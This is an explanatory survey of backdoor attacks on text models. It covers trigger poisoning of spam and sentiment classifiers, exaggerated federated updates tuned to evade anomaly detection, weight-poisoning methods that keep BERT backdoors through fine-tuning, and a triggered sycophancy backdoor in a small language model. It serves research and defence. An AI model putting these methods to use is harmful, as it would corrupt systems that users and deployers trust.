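# Backdoor attacks on text models: threat models and detection, from early classifiers to prompt-based systems

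## What is a backdoor in a text model, and how is it measured?

A backdoor in a text model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker adds it during training or by editing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The model works as its owner expects on any other input, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2017, under the name BadNets, and other researchers soon applied it to text models. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

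Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". A spammer gains access to a small part of the training data, adds the same odd phrase to some of the spam emails there, and changes their labels to "not spam". The phrase is the trigger, each altered email is a poisoned example, and "not spam" is the target label, the class the spammer wants emails with the trigger to receive. During training, the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer's new emails containing the phrase later reach people's inboxes, while the filter still blocks other spam.

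Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, ran almost exactly this experiment on the public Spam Assassin collection. Their triggers were short quotations like those people put at the bottom of emails. After they trained a filter on the poisoned collection, it let through nearly all spam containing the trigger quotation.

### The models under attack

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's word embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts these numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. The later layers of the network combine the embeddings into a label.

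Early neural classifiers learned from the developer's own labelled examples. Pretrained encoders such as BERT, which Google released in October 2018, added an earlier stage of training. An encoder turns a text into numbers that summarise it, and its makers train it on a large amount of general text before anyone has a particular task in mind. A user then downloads it, adds a small classifying layer and continues the training on perhaps a few thousand labelled emails. This further training is called fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) observed that most practitioners download weights from public sources because pretraining costs far too much, and asked what happens if an attacker has prepared those weights.

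A prompt is text placed around the input so that a language model's continuation answers a question about that input. To classify spam, developers could add "This message is" after the email and count only "junk" and "fine" as answers. They can write the prompt by hand or learn it through training, in which case it may be a sequence of embeddings that match no actual words.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

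Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both make a model misclassify altered inputs. In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for a change to the input that makes an unmodified model give the wrong answer, whereas in a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger and changes the model to respond to it. Kurita and colleagues made this distinction between their work and earlier research on universal adversarial triggers, which are word sequences that mislead an unmodified model on many different inputs.

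*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial from backdoor attacks by what the attacker controls. Adversarial attackers control the inputs to a model in use but not its training, while backdoor attackers control the training but not the inputs. This is slightly too simple, since someone still has to get the trigger into an input. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), accordingly lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Some backdoors, however, don't need control of test data. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers for a positive sentiment label, and ordinary reviewers would type those names unprompted.

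*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, found that backdoors and adversarial examples behave very similarly, so they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The programme's test team had to make its models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, so that detectors would respond to the planted triggers and little else. Ordinary errors also made detection harder, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained.

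Poisoning is the wider term for corrupting a model through its training, and most of it involves no trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack indiscriminate if it raises the model's error on clean inputs generally. NIST describes a case in which attackers filled spam training emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. An owner who monitors the model's accuracy will notice such an attack. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, without altering the inputs themselves. A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can decide later which texts to put the trigger in.

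### The training objective

Most backdoor attacks by poisoning fit one formula, given here in the notation of Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D_c} L(f(x;\theta),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x^*,\,y_t) \in D_p} L(f(x^*;\theta),\, y_t) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and f(x; θ) for its output on the text x. The loss L is smaller the better the output fits the label. D_c holds the clean examples, each with its correct label y. D_p holds the poisoned examples, where x* is a text with the trigger added and y_t is the target label. "Arg min" means the weights that make the total smallest, and θ_P is those weights, which define the backdoored model.

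The sum over clean examples keeps the model accurate on normal text. Without it, a model that answered "not spam" to everything would minimize the loss, and Kurita and colleagues kept clean examples of the other class in their poisoning data to rule that out. The sum over poisoned examples ties the trigger to the target label. Both sums can be small at once because almost no clean email contains the trigger phrase, so clean examples rarely conflict with poisoned ones. If the trigger were a common word such as "the", the two sums would conflict, and the backdoor would activate on unrelated texts, making it easy to notice.

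The formula still applies when the attacker does not run the training, because a victim who trains on the mixed data installs the backdoor themselves. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) point out in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that the victim minimises the same loss as always, and that splitting it into two sums only makes the effect visible.

An attacker who runs the training can give the backdoor more weight. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) defines the objective for large language models with averages in place of sums, so the backdoor counts as much as the entire normal task, however few poisoned examples there are. If the objective used sums, 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 would supply only one percent of the terms.

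### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. It indicates how much access the attacker needs. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) reported a success rate of around 95% on film reviews with a poisoning rate of only 1%. The total used as the denominator varies between papers. Roychoudhury and Veldanda describe their 10% in one place as a share of the training data and in another as a share of the spam in it. Spam made up about a fifth of their usable emails, so if the second description is right, the poisoning rate was about 2%. Guo and colleagues avoid this confusion by using a separate symbol for the rate within a class.

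Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. When the classes differ greatly in size, researchers often report an F1 score instead, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The attacker needs either score to stay close to an untampered model's, because it is the one the victim will check.

The attack success rate measures the backdoor itself:

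$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that receive the target label}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

Kurita and colleagues call the same quantity the label flip rate. It covers only inputs from classes other than the target, because passing a legitimate email as "not spam" is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. With more than two classes, the rate can understate how well a trigger works on a particular class. The test team that Reese and colleagues describe built triggers that work on only one source class. In a news classifier with four equally common topics, such a trigger could succeed on every sports story and still score about 33% over the three non-target topics.

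For a model that writes text, the target is a behaviour, and the attack succeeds when that behaviour appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a trigger phrase comes first. The success rate in this study is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the wrong suggestion.

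Neither accuracy nor success rate means much without the other. On the Enron email collection, Kurita and colleagues found that simple training on poisoned data let 97.1% of triggered spam through, but the F1 score on clean email fell from 99.0 to 41.0, and no company would keep such a filter. Their own more careful method let only 57.8% of triggered spam through, but it was the better backdoor because it held the F1 score at 98.8.

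### A worked example

Suppose the company's training collection has 20,000 emails, 5,000 of them spam. The spammer adds the phrase to 200 spam emails and relabels them as legitimate, so the poisoning rate is 1% (4% of the spam). The test set has 2,000 new emails, half of them spam. The company's filter is the backdoored model, and the clean model is a filter of the same design trained on the original collection. All the numbers are invented.

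| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails without the trigger, classified correctly | 1,950 of 2,000 (97.5%) | 1,940 of 2,000 (97%) |
| Spam with the trigger, passed as "not spam" | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |

Clean accuracy drops by half a point, which the company would probably attribute to chance. The attack success rate is 96%, but the clean model, trained without the phrase, also passes 120 of the triggered emails, or 12%. It might have missed 30 of those anyway and passed the other 90 because of the added words. The poisoning therefore accounts for 84 percentage points of the attack success rate.

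If the tester had also put the trigger into the 1,000 legitimate emails and counted those, the clean model's apparent success rate would be 55%, or 1,100 out of 2,000. Of those 1,100 emails, 980 would be legitimate ones that the model correctly let through.

Baselines vary widely in practice. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's clean filters already passed 12.1% of the spam with one quotation and 24.5% with the other. After poisoning, the rates were 100% and 99.4%. With the rare keywords used by Kurita and colleagues, the rates for clean models were 4.2% in sentiment classification, 7.3% in toxicity detection and 0.4% in spam detection.

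Shen and colleagues showed that a high attack success rate can be misleading, because a clean model may also give triggered texts the target label. They trained BERT on clean and poisoned versions of SST-2, a standard set of film review sentences, and tested both models on the same triggered texts. When the trigger was an inserted word, the success rate was 8.9% on the clean model and 100% on the poisoned one. When it was a particular sentence structure, the rates were 25.5% and 98.2%. When it was a style, such as verse or biblical prose, the clean model already gave the target label 79% to 85% of the time, and poisoning raised that to between 91% and 95%. On a hate speech dataset, poisoning raised the success rate of the style attacks by less than two percentage points.

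One reason is that rewriting a sentence as verse can change its meaning, so that the target label becomes the correct one. Another is that some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the attack's success rates on the poisoned and clean models, which is a better measure for judging a backdoor. An attack that also works on clean models is still useful to a spammer, who only needs the email to arrive, but its success isn't evidence of a backdoor. A low success rate doesn't prove that a model is clean either, because the attacker can lower it on purpose, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) showed with image classifiers.

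### Four questions for every threat model

Success rates can be compared only between attacks that make similar assumptions. A threat model states those assumptions, which for backdoors are the answers to four questions.

Backdoor attacks differ in what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker can only add examples to a dataset. If someone else assigns the labels, the poisoned examples must have correct labels, which is called a clean-label attack. An attacker who trains the model for a customer controls the data, the labels and the loss function. Other attackers publish model weights after training on poisoned data or editing the weights directly. In prompt-based systems, the attacker may supply the prompt.

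Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box" if it is full, "black-box" if there is little or none, and "grey-box" for anything in between, but they apply these labels inconsistently. Dai and Chen call their setting black-box although the attacker has a small amount of the training data, while Cheng and colleagues use grey-box for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and task but has none of the user's data. Listing what the attacker knows is safer, as Kurita and colleagues do. Their attacker never knows the settings of the victim's fine-tuning, and has either the victim's full dataset or only a substitute from a similar task. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence the victim uses and designs the backdoor to evade it.

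Some victims train a model from scratch on data they have collected. Others receive a finished model, check its accuracy and use it. A victim who fine-tunes a downloaded encoder changes its weights after the attacker loses access to them, which may weaken or erase the backdoor. Adapting the model with a prompt may leave most of the weights unchanged.

Cinà and colleagues name four resources a defender might have: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over the training, and the model's weights. Published defences assume very different combinations of these. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) considers two defenders, one who trains the model and can inspect the data, and one who receives only the finished weights. Both already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which is a considerable advantage. Khilar's defender has the suspect weights, the original base model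 and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, and does not run the suspect model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the defender can only run the model. This is an odd restriction for a downloaded model, since the user has the weights, but the paper's reasoning is that such users typically cannot compare them with the originals.

In Roychoudhury and Veldanda's threat model, the attacker is an outside supplier who controls the data and the training and knows everything about both. The victim is a small business that tests the filter on a modest set of clean emails and then deploys it. The business has only the finished model and those emails, and clean emails will not reveal the trigger phrase. If the business bought only the email collection and trained the filter itself, the attacker would no longer control the training, and the business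 would have the poisoned emails in its own files.

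## How did the first attacks on text classifiers work?

### Spam filters and BadNets

Attackers were corrupting spam filters well before anyone put a backdoor in a neural network. The filters of the early 2000s scored each word by how often it had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combined the scores of the words in each new message. Many kept learning from incoming mail, so anyone who could send an email could shift the scores. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

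In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They put 101 emails, each containing a whole dictionary of words, into a training set of about 10,000. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The attackers didn't need to change any labels, because the victim correctly labelled the emails as spam. In a narrower version, the attackers blocked one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of the words that email would probably contain.

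These attacks had no trigger and disrupted the filtering of ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that attack emails labelled as legitimate could get spam into the inbox, which is much closer to a backdoor, but they did not test this.

The text attacks adapted a design from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which the victim pays someone else to train an image classifier. The victim specifies the architecture and accepts the classifier if it is accurate enough on held-out test images. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but adding one would change the architecture. Instead, the attacker can add poisoned training examples that teach a single network both to classify images and to respond to the trigger.

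In the first experiment, which used handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the image's bottom right corner, where normal images are always dark. In attacks that relabeled one digit as another, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A classifier for US street signs misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoor still partly worked after retraining on Swedish signs, when the network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on triggered ones.

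### A sentence classifier and a keyboard

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, attacked five kinds of network, including one that classified sentences as positive or negative. In their threat model, the attacker downloads a trained model, alters it without access to its training data, and republishes the altered copy.

The attacker first picks a neuron with strong connections to the previous layer and computes a trigger that drives the neuron's value as high as possible. Because the attacker doesn't have the training data, they generate artificial inputs, adjusting each one until the model confidently assigns it to a particular class. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on these inputs, with and without the trigger, giving the triggered copies the target label. This strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label, while the untriggered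 copies preserve the model's normal behaviour.

For the sentence classifier, the trigger was a sequence of five words in an input of 64. With the trigger added, the model labeled as positive 90.8% of sentences from its own dataset and 88.6% of sentences from elsewhere. The attack lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 3.5 points and took less than two hours on a laptop. These success rates may overstate the trigger's effect, because Liu and colleagues define them over all triggered inputs, apparently including sentences that were positive to begin with. Their attacker also has to accept whatever trigger the computation produces. They thought a freely chosen trigger would look more natural, but it worked poorly when they tried one on a face recognition model.

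The other early text attack, by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, targeted the kind of model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. This isn't a classifier in the everyday sense, although it does choose among 50,000 possible words. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains it on its owner's messages and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the changes:

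$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i}(L_i - G)$$

G is the current shared model, G′ the next one, L_i the model that phone i returns, n the number of participants and η a setting for how far each round moves the shared model. A backdoor trained on one phone would normally vanish in the average. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X therefore exaggerates the change before sending it:

$$\tilde{L} = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

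The server multiplies by η/n, which cancels the exaggeration. The next shared model is then approximately X if the other phones' changes roughly cancel each other out, as they tend to late in training. In the word prediction experiment, the attacker had to multiply the change by 100.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with each user standing in for one phone. One backdoor made the model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is", a trigger that users type on their own. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, and the accuracy then gradually declined.

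With repeated attacks, eight malicious participants were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, in a task where ordinary predictions are right at most 20% of the time. Far more participants would need to poison their data to get the same effect without exaggerating their updates. The paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in one place and 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

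Backdoors with unusual trigger sentences lasted longest. Word embeddings made up 94% of this model's weights, and each phone changed only the embeddings of words its owner had used, so training rarely altered the embeddings of rare words. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, still uses a slightly reworded version of the pasta sentence.

### Dai and Chen's film reviews

Liu and colleagues backdoored text classifiers before Dai and Chen, whom *WeDef* (2022), a paper on defences, credits with introducing the attack. Bryant Chen and colleagues had also backdoored a movie review classifier in 2018 to test a way of finding poisoned examples. In 2019, Dai and Chen thoroughly tested a much weaker attacker, who can alter some of the training data but has no other influence on the training and doesn't know what kind of model the victim will use.

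Dai and Chen attacked a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM processes a text word by word and updates a set of numbers that serves as its memory, with learned "gates" controlling what it keeps and discards. A bidirectional one processes the text in both directions. A final layer turns the result into a label. They trained this model on 10,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, half positive and half negative, and tested it on another 10,000.

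To poison the data, they took between 50 and 500 negative reviews, inserted the same sentence into each and changed the labels to positive. The sentence had to be neutral and easy to fit into any review. The shortest was "I watched this 3D movie", and two longer versions also mentioned friends, a day and a cinema. They then put the sentence into 300 negative test reviews and counted how many the model classified as positive. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over five repetitions.

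| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The often-quoted 95% success rate at 1% poisoning therefore holds only for the longest trigger. With the five-word sentence, the model still classified nearly one in five triggered reviews as negative. Doubling the number of poisoned reviews to 200 nearly eliminated the difference. Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poisoning and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it, a drop the victim would have no reason to notice.

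A hundred reviews with 15 extra words each add only 1,500 words to the training set. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed about as many messages, but when its emails made up 2% of the collection, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. It needed more words because it had to change the scores of a large part of the vocabulary, while Dai and Chen's model had to learn only one sentence.

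Dai and Chen do not report how often the clean model classified triggered reviews as positive. It would presumably have done so sometimes, since it misclassified about 15% of ordinary reviews. This omission matters little for an attack success rate of 95% but more for one of 57.5%. The effect of trigger length is also uncertain, because the longer triggers contain different words. Dai and Chen left the influence of the trigger sentence's content to future work.

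Dai and Chen put the trigger sentence at random positions in the poisoned reviews, even in the middle of another sentence. In one example it falls between "but" and "I'll stick to Jackie Chan movies". If the trigger always came first in the training examples, the model might learn to respond to it only there. Because the position varies while the words and the label stay the same, the model learns to respond to the words wherever they appear. The attacker can then write a review to get past the classifier and put the trigger wherever it reads naturally, such as at the start or between two other sentences.

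However, the poisoned examples are much easier to spot than the reviews the attacker submits later. The attack relies on nobody reading the training data closely, because a reader could notice a sentence about a 3D film in the middle of another sentence, especially in a negative review labelled positive.

### Why text is harder than images

Dai and Chen needed a whole neutral sentence as a trigger, while Gu and colleagues needed only one pixel. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020), an early study of different kinds of text trigger, explains why. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. The attacker has to insert, delete or replace something, and a reader may see the change.

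A small change to a text can also alter its meaning. Adding one letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse the sentence, whereas a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The corners of an image are usually unimportant, but it is hard to predict which part of a text a classifier will ignore. Word order also matters, and models such as LSTMs are good at learning it, so an attacker has to choose the trigger's position carefully.

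A neutral sentence avoids most of these problems because it does not change the reviewer's opinion and fits in many places in a review. But it is still a fixed string of words, so anyone who sees it in several reviews can recognise it.

### What did researchers test?

The experiments covered fewer uses than the papers' introductions suggest. Liu and colleagues tested sentence sentiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested word suggestions, and Dai and Chen tested film reviews. Dai and Chen named spam detection as a possible target but ran no experiment on email. Two later papers, *BFClass* (2021) and *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), also illustrate the danger with a hypothetical attack on a spam filter.

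Experiments on spam came later, when Kurita and colleagues worked with the Enron emails in 2020 and Roychoudhury and Veldanda attacked a spam filter in 2023. Few backdoor experiments have been published on phishing, payment fraud or fake reviews. Results on film reviews are poor evidence about fake reviews, because a sentiment classifier predicts whether the writer liked the film, not whether the writer is genuine. A fraud system may also use account history or payment records, which don't change when an attacker adds a sentence to a message.

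Poisoning is a practical concern for filters in use. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, lists it among the main attacks on classifiers and describes "model skewing", in which attackers feed a classifier misleading data to shift the line between good and bad content in their favour. This makes it realistic to assume that attackers have access to training data, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used a trigger against a working fraud filter.

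### The threat model

The early text attackers had very different powers.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | What the victim does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Chen | A small share of the training examples, with their labels | Some of the training data, but not the model or training method | Trains the model, checks its accuracy and deploys it |
| Liu and colleagues | The weights of a copy of a published model | The whole model, but none of its training data | Downloads the copy and uses it |
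| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Data, training and updates on one or a few phones | The current shared model and how phones train it | Averages the updates and continues training |

The victim of Dai and Chen's attack has the best chance of finding it, because the poisoned reviews are in the training set. These reviews share an unusual sentence, and their labels contradict their text. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) soon used the first clue by searching the training data for the trigger's words.

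A user of Liu and colleagues' altered model has no such data, but could compare its weights with the original publisher's copy. Liu and colleagues also suggest examining the model's mistakes, because their backdoored face recogniser gave the target label unusually often when it was wrong. This is weaker evidence for a sentiment classifier with only two labels, where even an unaltered model may wrongly give one label more often than the other.

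In federated learning, the server could look for updates of unusual size, but encryption meant to protect users' privacy may prevent it from seeing individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also prepared for servers that can see them, by adding a penalty to the attacker's training loss for any update that the server's detector would flag as abnormal. The attacker's model therefore learned the backdoor and how to avoid detection at the same time.

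## How can a backdoor in a downloaded encoder survive fine-tuning?

The victim of Liu and colleagues' attack used the altered model without changing it. But people who download a pretrained encoder such as BERT usually fine-tune it first, on clean data that the attacker may never see. Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a backdoor can survive this fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who offers a copy of a well-known encoder or claims to have one adapted to a particular field.

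### The two-level problem

The attacker has to choose the weights to publish by how they will behave after someone else has changed them. In Kurita and colleagues' notation:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

Here θ is a candidate set of weights, and FT(θ) is the set the victim gets by fine-tuning from θ. The poisoning loss L_P is small when the fine-tuned model gives triggered texts the target label. On clean texts, the fine-tuned model must also match the accuracy of a model fine-tuned from untampered weights.

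Fine-tuning searches for the weights with the lowest loss, so the formula has one minimisation inside another. The attacker would have to fine-tune a candidate encoder from start to finish to evaluate it, and do so again after every small adjustment. The naive shortcut is to train the encoder on poisoned data and ignore the fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues call this BadNet, after the image attack.

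The shortcut can fail in two ways. Training on poisoned data can damage what the encoder learned in pretraining, which makes the victim's model less accurate. Fine-tuning can also erase the backdoor, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The victim's data contain no triggers, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't rise when the model stops responding to them, and fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary language processing to suit the victim's task.

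### A penalty on opposing gradients

Training moves the weights in small steps. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and each step moves the weights a short distance the other way. Let g_P be the gradient of the poisoning loss, g_FT the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and η the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. One step of fine-tuning then changes the poisoning loss by approximately

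$$-\eta\,(g_P \cdot g_{FT})$$

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. When it is negative, a step that helps the victim's task weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimise

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max(0,\; -\,g_P \cdot g_{FT})$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the inner product is negative. They call the method RIPPLe, for "Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning".

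Suppose a model has only two weights, and the attacker is choosing between two settings, A and B. This example uses invented numbers, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, and the gradients stay the same throughout.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Poisoning gradient | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Inner product | −5 | 1 |
| Poisoning loss before fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.40 |
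| Penalty | 1.00 | 0 |
| Poisoning loss plus penalty | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Poisoning loss after ten fine-tuning steps | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each fine-tuning step moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.01). At A, the change in the first weight raises the poisoning loss by 0.06 and the change in the second lowers it by 0.01, for a net rise of 0.05. At B, the same step lowers the loss by 0.01. A naive attacker would publish A, because its backdoor is stronger before fine-tuning. RIPPLe favours B, whose backdoor is stronger after fine-tuning.

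The penalty accounts for only one gradient step, but fine-tuning on SST-2, the film review dataset, takes about 6,000, and the gradient changes from step to step. The attacker also needs the victim's data to compute g_FT exactly. Without that data, Kurita and colleagues' attacker uses a proxy dataset, a public collection for a similar task.

### Replacing the trigger's embedding

As in the keyboard attack, training barely changes the embeddings of rare words, so the trigger's embedding is a good place to keep part of a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues used five meaningless two-letter strings as triggers. Before applying RIPPLe, they gave these strings a new embedding in a three-step procedure they call embedding surgery.

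The researchers first trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for the target label. Using a proxy dataset, they adjusted these scores to favour frequent words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's texts, and picked the ten highest-scoring words. For positive sentiment, these would probably be words like "great" and "amazing". They then fine-tuned a separate model on clean data and averaged its embeddings of the ten words. Finally, they replaced the trigger's embedding with this average, so the encoder represents the meaningless string as a blend of the ten words.

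The combined method, called RIPPLES, does the surgery before RIPPLe. When Kurita and colleagues did the surgery afterward, the success rate was lower with every dataset they tried.

### Results on sentiment, toxicity and spam

The table shows attack success rates after the victim's fine-tuning. The clean score, in brackets, is accuracy for sentiment and F1 for the other two tasks. Models fine-tuned from clean weights scored 92.9, 80.2 and 99.0.

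| Task and attacker's data | Naive attack | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, victim's data | 100% (91.5) | 100% (93.1) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, IMDB proxy | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
| Toxicity, victim's data | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw proxy | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
| Enron spam, victim's data | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
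| Enron spam, Ling-Spam proxy | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

Sentiment classifiers are easy to backdoor. RIPPLES was most useful when IMDB was the proxy dataset, but when Kurita and colleagues used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, the naive attack also reached 100% success and lowered accuracy by only about two points. On toxicity detection, RIPPLES clearly helped an attacker who lacked the victim's data.

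Spam filters were much harder to backdoor. With RIPPLe alone, the filter let through no more triggered spam than a clean filter does. RIPPLES got much more through, but it kept F1 almost unchanged only when the attacker had the victim's training emails. With the proxy data, F1 fell to 68.8, low enough that the victim would probably discard the filter. Kurita and colleagues also had to insert 30 trigger words into each Enron email, compared with one in each film review sentence. They suspect that the spam signals in these emails, such as drug names and get-rich-quick schemes, are too strong for a trigger to override easily.

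The backdoor's survival also depends on the victim's training settings. When Kurita and colleagues raised the victim's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 32 examples to 8, RIPPLES's success rate on sentiment fell from 100% to 63.1% with the victim's data, and to between 50% and 56% with proxies. The higher learning rate caused nearly all of the drop. Raising it alone reduced success to 65.0%, while cutting the batch size alone left it at 99.7%.

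The attacker couldn't repair the loss by poisoning at the same higher learning rate. Kurita and colleagues suggest that victims could defend themselves with a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. This is a partial defence at best. Under the harsher settings, clean models lost two points of accuracy, the backdoor usually still worked on more than half of the triggered reviews, and the toxicity backdoor kept a success rate of between 82% and 100%.

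### Changing a single embedding

If the embedding holds so much of the backdoor, the attacker may not need to alter anything else. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) froze all of BERT except the trigger's embedding, which is 768 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. They inserted the trigger into many texts and adjusted its embedding by gradient descent until the model gave those texts the target label. After each step they rescaled the embedding to its original length, so that an unusually large one wouldn't reveal the attack.

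Before any fine-tuning, such a model gives exactly the same output as the original on every text without the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need clean examples of the task, which other attacks use to keep the model accurate. Yang and colleagues backdoored finished classifiers using 20,000 Wikipedia passages with the trigger inserted. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy stayed at 92.55%. When they trained the whole model on such passages instead, accuracy fell to 62.39%.

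The backdoor also survived fine-tuning, which can weaken it only through changes elsewhere in the network. Yang and colleagues poisoned models with one of two film review collections and then fine-tuned them on the same collection or the other one:

| Poisoned with | Fine-tuned on | Naive attack | RIPPLES | One embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 94.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
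| IMDB | IMDB | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 34.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

RIPPLES and the single embedding had nearly the same success rates, but on IMDB, RIPPLES lowered accuracy by almost five points, while the single embedding didn't lower it at all. In these fine-tuning tests, however, the attacker always had film reviews. Yang and colleagues tested the Wikipedia version only on finished classifiers, so their results don't show that an attacker with no task data can create a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

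### Poisoning the early layers

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for a part of the network that fine-tuning leaves alone. Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers of BERT's twelve-layer base version. The naive attack and RIPPLe compute their loss from the last layer's output, so they put most of the backdoor near the top, where fine-tuning is most likely to erase it.

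Li and colleagues instead attach the same small classifier to the output of every layer and add up the losses:

$$L = \sum_i \left[ L_P(F(\hat{H}^i),\, y_t) + L_{FT}(F(H^i),\, y) \right]$$

H^i is layer i's summary of a clean text, and Ĥ^i is its summary of the same text with the trigger added. F is the shared classifier, y is the correct label and y_t is the target label. The printed equation appears to swap the clean and triggered texts. The first layers can lower this loss only by responding to the trigger themselves.

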